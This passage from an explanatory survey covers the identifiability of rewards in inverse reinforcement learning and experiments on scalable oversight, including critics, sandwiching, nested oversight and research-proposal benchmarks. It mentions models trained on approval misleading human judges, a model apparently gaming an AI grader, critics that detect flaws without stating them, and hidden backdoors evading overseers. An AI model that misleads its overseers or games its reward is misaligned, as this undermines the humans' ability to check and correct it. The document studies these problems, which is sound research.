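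The same problem arises when actions have uncertain outcomes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that behaviour reveals only the average reward of an action, not the reward for each possible outcome. Suppose a robot reaches for a cup and knocks it over one time in ten. Rewards of 1 for success and 0 for a spill average 0.9, and so do rewards of 2 and −9. If a slippery cup raises the chance of a spill to one half, the averages become 0.5 and −3.5. If leaving the cup alone is worth 0, only the first pair of rewards now makes reaching worthwhile.

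Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, and for any number, there is a reward that fits the old behaviour and gives the action that number as its average reward in the new environment. So Russell's argument that rewards carry over to a changed environment holds for the true reward, but not for every reward that fits the behaviour.

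### A second environment

Watching the same person after the swap would expose the false reward, because it predicts that they almost always press green in A, but they usually press red. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two environments is often enough to recover the reward, except for a constant added to every reward, which never affects behaviour.

Let D be the value of room B minus the value of room A. Under the old wiring, the person in A presses green 71 percent of the time, so pressing green is worth log(0.71/0.29) ≈ 0.9 more than pressing red. Going to B accounts for 0.9D of that difference, so the immediate reward for green must exceed the one for red by 0.9 − 0.9D.

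After the swap, red leads from A to B, and the person presses it in A 71 percent of the time. The immediate reward for green must now exceed the one for red by 0.9D − 0.9. D cannot have changed, because the wiring in B is the same and the person behaves there as before. The two expressions agree only if D = 1. Both buttons then carry the same reward, and a step in B is worth 1 more than a step in A, which matches the true rewards.

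Two people who want the same things but have different discount factors would also work, since the more patient one gives more weight to where a button leads. In general, the two cases have to differ enough to separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues state this as a condition on a system of linear equations, and warn that the answer is unstable if the condition only just holds. Suppose that, instead of swapping the buttons, the electrician makes green in A fail 1 percent of the time. Solving for D then means dividing by 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. An error of 0.01 in the measured advantage of green over red therefore shifts D by more than 1, which is larger than D itself. Getting the error down to 0.01 takes about 50,000 presses.

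One environment is also enough if the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the room. The buttons then have no rewards of their own, so 0.9 − 0.9D = 0 and D = 1. Adversarial IRL's guarantee relies on the same assumption, which is true in the two-room example.

### Filling the gap by assumption

Economists usually have one environment and can't change it, so they fill in the missing numbers by assumption. The standard assumption is that they know the reward of one action, often doing nothing, in every state. This *normalisation* supplies all n missing numbers, one for each of the n states, and so leaves exactly one reward function.

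Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", and the two rooms show why. Red keeps the person where they are, so an economist might reasonably treat it as doing nothing and set its reward to 0 in both rooms. In A, this requires 0 + 0.9h(A) − h(A) = 0, so h(A) = 0. In B, it requires 1 + 0.9h(B) − h(B) = 0, so h(B) = 10. These are the potentials in the table, so the natural normalisation produces the reward that keeps the agent in A for ever after the swap. That reward fits the old data as well as the true reward does.

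Van der Laan and colleagues prove that even when the normalisation is wrong, the difference in value between any two policies stays correct as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. From A, moving to B and staying there has a true value of 9, and never leaving A has a true value of 0. The shaped reward gives the same values. From B, it gives staying a value of 0 instead of 10, but every policy is off by the same 10.

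The two rewards also predict the same new frequencies when a known toll is added. If someone charges 20 for each move from A to B, both rewards make the move worth 9 − 20 = −11. This works because adding the toll to the true reward and then shaping it gives the same result as adding the toll to the shaped reward. Rawat and Rust cite Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues, who identified further classes of predictions that stay the same under both rewards. Predictions fail when a change affects where actions lead or how heavily the future counts. The reward values also can't be read as measures of, for example, how much the person enjoys being in B.

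The choice of normalisation can be based on evidence. Van der Laan and colleagues let the observer fix any weighted average of the rewards in each state, instead of the reward of one action. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply the average. Their method first estimates how often people take each action, then solves one linear Bellman-type equation to find the matching reward. It also works better when the do-nothing option is rare in the data, because earlier methods relied heavily on those few cases.

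### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues extended the analysis to other evidence, including the comparisons that train reward models. For each kind, they asked which changes to the reward would leave an unlimited supply of that evidence unchanged:

| Evidence | What it leaves open | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any reward that makes the same actions best | Yes |
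| Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its outcomes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and steps no run can reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only steps that can never happen | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale, and in some environments nearly everything except the order of the rewards | Not always |

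The first row leaves the most rewards possible. In the two rooms, an optimal person's behaviour fits any reward that gives 0 to the two buttons they press and negative numbers to the other two, whether those numbers are −1 and −1 or −1 and −1,000. The frequency of mistakes in noisy behaviour rules out most of these rewards.

The fourth row looks like very good news for reward modelling. If people compare clips and err exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, their answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. This is compatible with the earlier point that adding a constant to every reward makes no difference to the comparisons in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Those clips were all the same length, while the theorem allows comparisons between clips of different lengths, even between one step and no steps at all.

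A judge who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the rewards than one who never does. Suppose a task can end in a bad, fair or good outcome, with rewards of either 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 1 and 1.5. A perfect judge always prefers good to fair in both cases, while a noisy judge does so 99.99 percent of the time in the first case and 62 percent in the second. The difference between the two sets of rewards matters when an action has uncertain results. A coin toss between good and bad is worth 5 with the first set, which is better than a certain fair outcome, but 0.75 with the second, which is worse.

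Relying on this in practice would be unwise. The information lies in the precise pattern of mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues stress that other kinds of noise may not carry it. Measuring a 99.99 percent preference would also take tens of thousands of repetitions. If some answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, all large gaps look almost alike. Asking about gambles directly is more robust. Someone who says whether they would take a fair outcome over the coin toss gives information about the size of the gaps without having to make any mistakes. With enough such questions, only the scale of the reward and some potential shaping remain undetermined.

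Combining two kinds of evidence helps if each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so they expect more benefit from collecting evidence in several environments. Even the best evidence in the table gives no information about steps that were impossible when people gave their feedback. Under the old wiring, no clip shows someone pressing green in A and staying there, so a reward model has to extrapolate the reward for that step from similar ones.

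### Which mistakes in the model do harm

The results so far assume that people behave as the model predicts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Skalse (2025), examines how much a slight error in the behavioural model can distort the inferred reward. Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so misspecification may be manageable if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, but may be insurmountable in practice if they can cause large ones.

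Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a first answer. They assumed unlimited data and set two standards for the inferred reward. The lower one is that it must have the same best policies as the true reward. The higher one is that it must rank all policies in the same order, which matters because a real agent often ends up with a policy that isn't the best. For an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality, the results are:

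| What the observer has wrong | Best policies guaranteed? | Whole ranking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| The overall level of noise | Yes | Yes |
| How errors depend on the stakes, when the best action is still the most common | Yes | No |
| The most common action is not the best one | No | No |
| The discount factor | No | No |
| Where actions lead | No | No |

A driver who takes the faster road on 60 percent of trips, whether it saves one minute or thirty, belongs in the second row. The observer correctly identifies which roads she prefers but concludes that a long delay bothers her no more than a short one. The driver who avoids the bridge because she thinks it is jammed belongs in the third row.

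Getting the noise level wrong only multiplies the reward by a constant, which is harmless unless another term, such as the earlier penalty for moving to B, is added to the reward.

Observers who assume perfectly optimal behaviour get no guarantee under any error, even by the lower standard. This supports the shift to noisy models that began in 2007. But the last two rows apply to almost every model in use, noisy or not. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result more surprising, since researchers often choose the factor rather arbitrarily.

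In that paper, they supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies. Their next paper tested this idea with STARC, a measure of the distance between two rewards. STARC removes differences that come from potential shaping or from how reward is divided among outcomes, scales both rewards to the same size, and compares what is left. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are opposites.

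Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that if the assumed discount factor or the assumptions about where actions lead are even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible. This matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

The reason is that a reward can contain large amounts that nearly cancel. Suppose a woman is just willing to accept a prize today in return for a cost of 100 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future costs add up to 0.9 × 100/(1 − 0.9) = 900, so the prize must be worth slightly more than 900 to her. An observer who knows the costs but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 will conclude that the prize is worth only about 809. An agent that uses this reward with the correct discount factor will turn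 the prize down.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can do the same. If B is worth 0.001 more than A to someone, that person presses green in A 50.02 percent of the time. If B is worth 0.001 less, they press green in A 49.98 percent of the time. The two rewards are exact opposites, at a distance of 1, and telling them apart would take millions of presses.

These theorems are about the worst case, and there are reasons to think ordinary cases are less bad. In the last example, the person hardly cares which room they are in, but STARC ignores the size of the stakes and counts the mistake as total. In the prize example, an agent that planned with the same wrong discount factor would accept it, as the woman did. More generally, an agent that uses the same wrong assumptions in the same environment reproduces the observed preferences between actions, because the observer chose the reward to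 fit them. The errors appear when an agent uses the reward in a different environment or with a corrected assumption.

Restricting the possible rewards can also remove the worst cases. In the two rooms, an observer who assumes that only the room matters and uses a discount factor of 0.89 infers that a step in B is worth 0.9/0.89 ≈ 1.01 more than a step in A, an error of about 1 percent. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions may help, but point out that the true reward has to satisfy them. They recommend inspecting inferred rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence.

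Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use declared limits on error, described earlier, instead of a detailed behavioural model. They prove that maximum entropy methods and methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators can both stay wrong by a fixed amount in cases where their own method, given true limits, can get arbitrarily close to the right answer. Likelihood-based methods tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it is a mistake.

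### People who change their minds

The discount factor of an MDP may be the wrong model for people. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, the model of temptation used for Alice and the doughnuts, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what behaviour reveals about people who discount in this or any other non-standard way, and concludes that it generally does not reveal enough to identify the best policy. Noisy behaviour with ordinary discounting always reveals enough, as long as the model is right.

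Their example of hyperbolic discounting is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, while going home at any point is worth 0. With k = 1, as for Alice, the full plan looks worthwhile at the start, because −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has paid, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

A second person could behave identically while getting a reward of 1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and 0 afterwards. At the start, buying is worth 1 because they expect to go home afterwards. After buying, exercising is worth −1. If both people are naive about their future choices and make Boltzmann errors, both buy the membership 73 percent of the time and then exercise 27 percent of the time.

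Yet a helper should treat them differently. Judged from the start, the first person's best plan is to buy the membership and exercise, so a friend who drags them to the gym is helping them. The second person's best plan is to buy it and go home. A helper could not tell the two apart by watching them in this situation, however long it watched, but it might by asking them.

Ordinary discounting is the only kind under which a person's ranking of plans never changes with time. Under any other kind, someone may want to exercise when they buy a gym membership but not when they arrive at the gym. Somebody then has to decide which of these preferences defines what is "best" for that person, and so which one a helper should serve.

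### From small tables to large networks

The theorems mostly concern environments with finitely many states and actions, and allow every possible table of rewards. A large neural reward model instead learns from limited data about more situations than anyone could list, and its design and training make it favour some rewards over others. Two rewards that fit the data equally well are therefore not equally likely to result from training. For example, a network given a picture of the room but not the buttons could not learn the harmful reward in the table above.

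Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper gives a simple result for cases where the true reward is likely to belong to a restricted set, such as rewards that are zero in most states. If that likelihood is 95 percent, and the learning method always picks a reward from the set when one fits, then any guarantee that holds within the set holds with at least 95 percent probability. For a large network, the hard part is identifying the set.

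The results about comparisons apply fairly directly to chatbots if we treat the prompt as the starting state, each added word as an action and the finished answer as a complete run. People normally compare answers to the same prompt, so we can't learn from their choices whether one prompt deserves higher rewards than another. We also can't learn how the reward for an answer divides among its words. Neither gap affects which complete answer scores highest. Adding a word always has the same effect on the text, so nobody can change what an action does. An agent that runs programs or sends emails lacks that protection, because the same action can have different results in different places.

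The theorems' negative results still hold with limited data, because it can't resolve anything that unlimited data of the same kind leaves open. For a large network, only its built-in tendencies or extra assumptions can fill those gaps. The encouraging results are less secure. An unlimited number of comparisons, with the right kind of noise, would determine the reward of everything that can happen, but over-optimisation occurs in reward models trained on a limited number.

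## 2021 to 2026: tests of AI-assisted evaluation

The theorems about comparisons assume that judges can tell which of two results is better, apart from random errors. Recursive reward modelling is meant for work where people can't do this unaided. For it to succeed, an assistant has to improve a person's judgement, training on the improved judgements has to produce a more capable agent, and that agent has to be good enough to help people judge harder work. Since 2021 researchers have tested these steps, mostly one at a time.

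### Books in pieces

The first test was also the most complete. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, in a project that Leike and Christiano managed. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and kept combining the results until one summary covered the book, which usually took three rounds of combining in total.

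People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of its summaries to train a reward model. Someone judging a summary of several chapters read the model's summaries of shorter passages instead of the chapters themselves. This saved a great deal of time, because reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average and summarising it took another hour. Together, these took over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

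For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's summaries and the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 percent scored 5, a score that some human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries scored much lower than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

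Wu and colleagues split up the writing as well as the judging, so their experiment differs from the full recursion, although it also had several levels of help and used people's assisted judgements to train the model. The model that wrote the final summary saw only the summaries below it, and so did the person who compared its attempts during training. In the 2018 proposal, an agent could read the entire novel and write about it in any way, and the assistants would only help the user check the result. Wu and colleagues say their method counts as recursive reward modelling if we treat the lower summaries as help for the evaluator.

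The distinction matters when a lower summary is wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model received only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller judging the next summary up would see the mistaken version and approve a summary that repeated it, because labellers were told to judge each summary only against the text the model had received.

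Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and looking up anything that seemed contradictory. They chose the simpler version partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time. Judging against the book would also have complicated their software and made the labellers' job harder.

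Errors did accumulate, and summaries of whole books scored clearly lower than summaries at any single step. Labellers also agreed with each other less when they worked from less coherent summaries, so poor assistance led to noisier feedback as well as poorer text.

Training at the upper levels added little. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and the first summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as a model trained at every level. The last of the large models trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not work out why. So most of the success with whole books seems to come from applying a skill the model learned on short passages. There is little sign that feedback at one level made better feedback possible at the next.

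### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) divided the task of evaluating a summary into parts, but not the task of writing it. A language model answered a question about a passage with a short summary, then wrote critiques of it. In one example, the passage is a story about a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the game Minecraft. The model wrote that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, then criticized its summary for not mentioning the video game.

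Labellers found about 50 percent more flaws when they had the model's critiques than when they did not. When a person had written a deliberately misleading summary, labellers with critiques found the intended flaw 50 percent more often. Most of the flaws that assisted labellers reported came directly from the critiques, so their job was largely to decide which critiques were right.

This is good evidence for one level of help, but not for the next step, because Saunders and colleagues did not train a new summariser on the assisted judgements. They also counted flaws found, which is slightly different from measuring whether people chose the better of two summaries. Someone who finds three more trivial flaws in the better summary may choose the worse one.

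Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, whose flaws were harder to find. This is encouraging for recursive reward modelling, because an assistant is useful only if its criticism improves as fast as the agent's ability to produce convincing work. Critiques also helped the larger models improve their own summaries.

The same models had learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had a flaw. A model might correctly answer yes for the Minecraft summary and then, when asked to describe the flaw, criticise something that is fine. Saunders and colleagues compared the two abilities at different model sizes and found no clear sign that the gap between them narrowed as models grew. They concluded that even large models may have information about flaws that they do not put into words. They had trained the same model on both tasks to rule out the explanation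 that one model had more knowledge than another.

This gap is a serious problem for recursive reward modelling because the user is supposed to make the final judgement, and can't evaluate a flaw that the assistant detects but can't explain. A developer could use the assistant's yes-or-no verdict directly as a reward. But the user would then have to trust the verdict without being able to check it, and the inductive argument that each agent is aligned depends on the user being able to judge.

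### Working with an assistant that makes mistakes

In the same year, Samuel Bowman and colleagues studied what people can do with the help of an assistant they have reason to distrust. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses a design called *sandwiching*. The researchers pick a task that experts can do but that neither the participants nor the model can do reliably alone. The participants then work with the model, and the researchers use the experts' answers only to mark the results at the end.

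The participants used a chatbot to help them answer multiple-choice questions about specialist subjects and about long stories that they had no time to read properly. Their instructions suggested asking for quotations and searching the story to check that they were real, asking for the best arguments for and against each answer, or asking the chatbot to criticise its earlier answers. The chatbot rarely contradicted itself, so one early mistake could distort its later replies. Participants could reset the conversation to remove the mistake.

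People with the chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than people without it. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) quotes the finding that participants managed to "extract trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models". Quotations can help with this because a participant who has not read a story can check in seconds whether a quoted sentence appears in the text, even though they can't tell whether the chatbot has understood the ending.

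This experiment again used one level of help and did no training on the results. The lack of training probably made the task easier, because the chatbot had not been rewarded for getting these participants to accept wrong answers. An agent trained on people's approval has an incentive to find real quotations that point to the wrong conclusion, and people already tend to trust fluent answers.

### Critics for code

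In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reward modelling to train the assistant itself, which is the first step of the recursion. The assistants, called critics, were language models that read code and described what was wrong with it. To give the critics known bugs to find, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just noticed it.

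McAleese and colleagues then tried the critics on code with mistakes that language models had made naturally. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT's training data that people had rated "flawless". Most of those examples weren't code, so the critics were useful well outside the material they had trained on.

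The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which can lead a reviewer to reject sound code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

A person can help here by dismissing false warnings, even without finding any extra bugs. Suppose that 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug. The critic flags 16 of those 20 but also 24 of the 80 sound programs, so only 40 percent of its warnings are real. A reviewer then checks each warning, wrongly dismissing one real bug and correctly dismissing 16 false ones. That leaves 15 real bugs among 23 warnings, or 65 percent. The reviewer only had to check specific claims about specific lines, which is much easier than searching 100 programs for errors.

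The reviewer can't do anything about the four bugs that the critic missed. If the programs came from an agent in training, the ones with those bugs would earn the same reward as sound code, and the agent would learn to make more mistakes of that kind. McAleese and colleagues measured how well people and critics reviewed code, but not how training on those reviews affected an agent, so we can't tell from their results how quickly this would happen.

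### More than one level

Saunders and McAleese both studied only critiques. Xueru Wen and colleagues went on to study critiques of critiques in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). They hypothesised that judging a critique is easier than writing one, that judging the judgement is easier still, and so on. For example, suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a list, and a critic objects that it crashes when the list is empty. A second critic replies that the function's second line already handles empty lists. A person who could not have reviewed the function can settle the dispute by reading that line.

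Wen and colleagues found encouraging evidence for the hypothesis in experiments with people and with models. Their scheme resembles the alternating "there exists" and "for every" of the 2018 proposal and has the same weakness. Each reply narrows the dispute to a smaller point, so later replies do not address a flaw that the first critic never mentioned. Given the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between detecting flaws and stating them, the first critic could detect a flaw without stating it, and extra levels would not recover it.

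In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues asked how many levels of nested oversight would be best. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. The researchers treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger agent and give both sides Elo ratings, as in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9 percent of the points.

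A simplified version of their calculation shows when nesting helps. Let G be the total gap in ability and n the number of steps, so the gap at each step is G/n. Let a be the overseer's advantage, in rating points, from having the easier job. If one failure anywhere ruins the whole chain, the probability of success is

[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

For a total gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Success with no advantage | Success with a 400-point advantage |
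|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | under 0.1% | 31% |

If overseeing is no easier than the agent's side of the game, every extra step makes oversight worse. If it is much easier, two steps are better than one, but ten are much worse, because even an overseer who is very likely to succeed at each step will probably fail at one of them. The advantage a measures how much easier evaluation is than production, so the best number of steps depends on how well the proposal's assumption that evaluation is easier holds for the task.

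Engels and colleagues measured the ratings by having models of different abilities play four games. For nested oversight across a 400-point rating gap, they estimate a 51.7 percent chance of success at debate, 13.5 percent at Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0 percent at finding a backdoor hidden in code and 9.4 percent at a war game. The chances are lower for larger gaps.

These figures are discouraging, but they are extrapolations. Nobody built the chains, and a real project could check an agent several times before trusting it, or discard one that failed. The low figure for backdoors is perhaps the most informative, because McAleese and colleagues' critics were good at finding bugs in code. Those bugs were accidental or inserted by contractors, whereas an adversary can hide a backdoor where an overseer is least likely to look.

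### From helping judges to replacing them

AI companies have meanwhile taken a simpler approach, letting language models make the judgments themselves. In 2022 Anthropic described *constitutional AI*, in which a language model compared pairs of answers using written principles and chose the less harmful one. These choices replaced human judgments of harmfulness in training the reward model, but people still judged which answers were more helpful. In 2024 OpenAI described *deliberative alignment*, in which a judge model used the company's safety policy to score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

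With both methods, people write down a standard and a model applies it, so they do not judge each answer themselves, with or without help. This saves a lot of work, but it brings back part of the problem that reward modelling was meant to avoid, because someone must state in advance what counts as good. A language model can interpret "avoid harm" far more sensibly than the boat-race program could interpret a points total. Writing the standard is easier for safety rules, which a company can largely spell out, than for the quality of a novel.

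Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained a reward model that writes principles suited to the question, then a critique of each answer, then the scores. Running it several times and adding up the scores made it more accurate. People can also inspect the written critique, as in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, although usually nobody reads it during training.

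An agent can over-optimise against an AI judge as it can against any reward model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained about this in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, his November 2026 review of OpenAI's latest model. He found the model extremely good at hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, and thought it seemed to pursue whatever an AI grader would rate highly. We would expect this behaviour from a model that had learned what its AI judge rated highly, but his impression comes from using the model and from other users' reactions, and is not evidence of how OpenAI trained it.

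### Choosing between research proposals

One of the main examples in the 2018 proposal was an agent that writes research papers, with a second agent to review them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to the reviewer's job by asking language models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The benchmark tested the models alone and did not measure whether researchers judged better with their help.

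Baig and colleagues started from 93 human-written proposals for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated them, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals from 45 of these questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

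At first the experts barely agreed. The table shows how often researchers from the other discussion pair had the same preference between two proposals written for the same question:

| Judgements counted | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

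Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It helped only where the researchers ended up confident, and the last row is based on fewer than 20 pairs. To get a larger set, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs, all with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points. They estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77 percent of the time. A more common measure gives 83 percent, but it covers only the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

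The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time. The other 18 were within the range that guessing would produce, with the lowest at about 41 percent. Fable 5's result could also be luck. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would have about a 4 percent chance of getting at least 55 right, so if all 19 models guessed, there would be a roughly even chance that the best did as well as Fable 5. Fable 5's improvement when it was free to reason for longer is some evidence against luck. It rose from 48 to 60 percent, and from 46 to 58 percent in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time, but both versions use the same pairs, so the two gains are not independent evidence.

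Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they and the researchers had been told not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs from different questions. Together with its overall score, that implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, far fewer than guessing would. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

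Companies train language models to answer the question they are given, so it isn't surprising that the models rate proposals highly for doing the same. A research agent trained with such a reviewer would learn to write proposals that answer the request, whether or not the project is worth doing, much as the novelist in the earlier example gave up originality because nobody was checking for it.

Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap, but their results give little sign that progress in other areas had carried over to this one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance on this benchmark. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models.

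The comparison with people is limited evidence. The 77 percent describes pairs that the researchers had already found easy, so it is a poor measure of how well experts judge proposals in general. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people and models had both worked too quickly. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote relatively little and could not search the web. More importantly, nobody carried out the proposals. The labels record what ten people from two organisations preferred, so a model that disagrees with them might occasionally be right.

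### Where judging is easier than doing

Wu and colleagues timed their labellers as they wrote and compared summaries. For a short passage, reading took 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took another 4 minutes, and comparing two finished summaries took 1.5 minutes. Labellers compared three pairs for each passage, which reduced the total time to 1.8 minutes per comparison, against 6.5 minutes per written summary. Once the model was reasonably good, comparisons also improved it more than written summaries did. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

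For a whole book, most of this advantage disappears. An unaided judge has to spend the same 12 hours reading as someone writing a summary, and saves at most the hour of writing. Judging is much faster only if the judge can rely on summaries of the parts, but then any mistakes in those summaries carry over into the judgment. So whether evaluation is easier than production can depend on whether the help is accurate, which the evaluation was supposed to establish.

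AI assistance has worked best when it reduced a large question to a smaller one that a person could check directly, without having to trust the assistant. Participants could look for a quotation in a story, and a contractor could test whether a supposed bug in a program was real.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments for a fixed research problem. The model chose an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then chose the next one. On eight AI research tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert with 2.3 times less compute for its experiments. The uncertainty is large (from 1.15 to 4.37 times), but even the low end is better than the experts. These models saw a result after every experiment, whereas the models in TASTE had to judge which project was worth starting and got no feedback.

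Language models seem to be weak at producing research ideas as well as at judging them, the weakness TASTE found. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the broad directions of the published research but did far worse on concrete approaches. Similarity to later papers is an imperfect measure of quality, since a truly original idea would score badly.

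Language models can easily produce plausible-looking proposals, which even experts find hard to judge. Baig and colleagues examined recordings of the researchers' discussions and found that 17 percent of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. An assistant could probably prevent many of those. But 23 percent came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and another 21 percent came from different views of what makes a project valuable. An assistant can set out both sides of such a disagreement, but the user has nothing to check them against until someone has done the research.

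## 2017 to 2026: the quality of human feedback

Every reward model starts from people's judgements, made with or without an assistant's help, and those judgements can have four kinds of problem. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a question about mixing a medicine with alcohol. A judge might press the wrong key (random error), prefer the longer answer because it looks more thorough (bias), or not know that the chatbot skipped the page with the warning on it (missing information). Two judges might also disagree without either being wrong, because one wants blunt advice and the other wants tact. Collecting more judgements of the same kind averages out the random errors, but it only makes the reward model more confident in what it has learned from the other three problems.

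### Asking the same person twice

One way to measure random error is to repeat a question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people made 75 comparisons between chatbot answers and repeated them three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of cases. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had first called it "slightly better".

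If each person has a fixed preference and accidentally reverses it equally often on both days, 68 percent agreement means that 20 percent of answers are wrong, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for many reversals between answers of similar quality, but almost none when one is far better. So the 74 percent suggests that some errors don't become rarer as the difference in quality grows, although it comes from only 46 comparisons.

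People also disagree with each other a good deal, as the researchers who scored AI safety proposals did. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that when students with Python experience judged whether programs were correct, their verdicts correlated at 0.63.

To see what errors do to a reward model, suppose that 25 percent of all answers come out reversed. This is the same as deciding half of them by tossing a coin. If the chance of choosing the better option would otherwise be p, it becomes 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p:

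| True reward gap | Better option chosen, no reversals | Better option chosen, 25% reversed | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 74.7% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 75.0% | 1.10 |

With enough comparisons we can still tell which option is better, though small gaps take about four times as many. But unless the formula allows for the reversals, no gap will look larger than log 3, or about 1.10, however many comparisons we collect.

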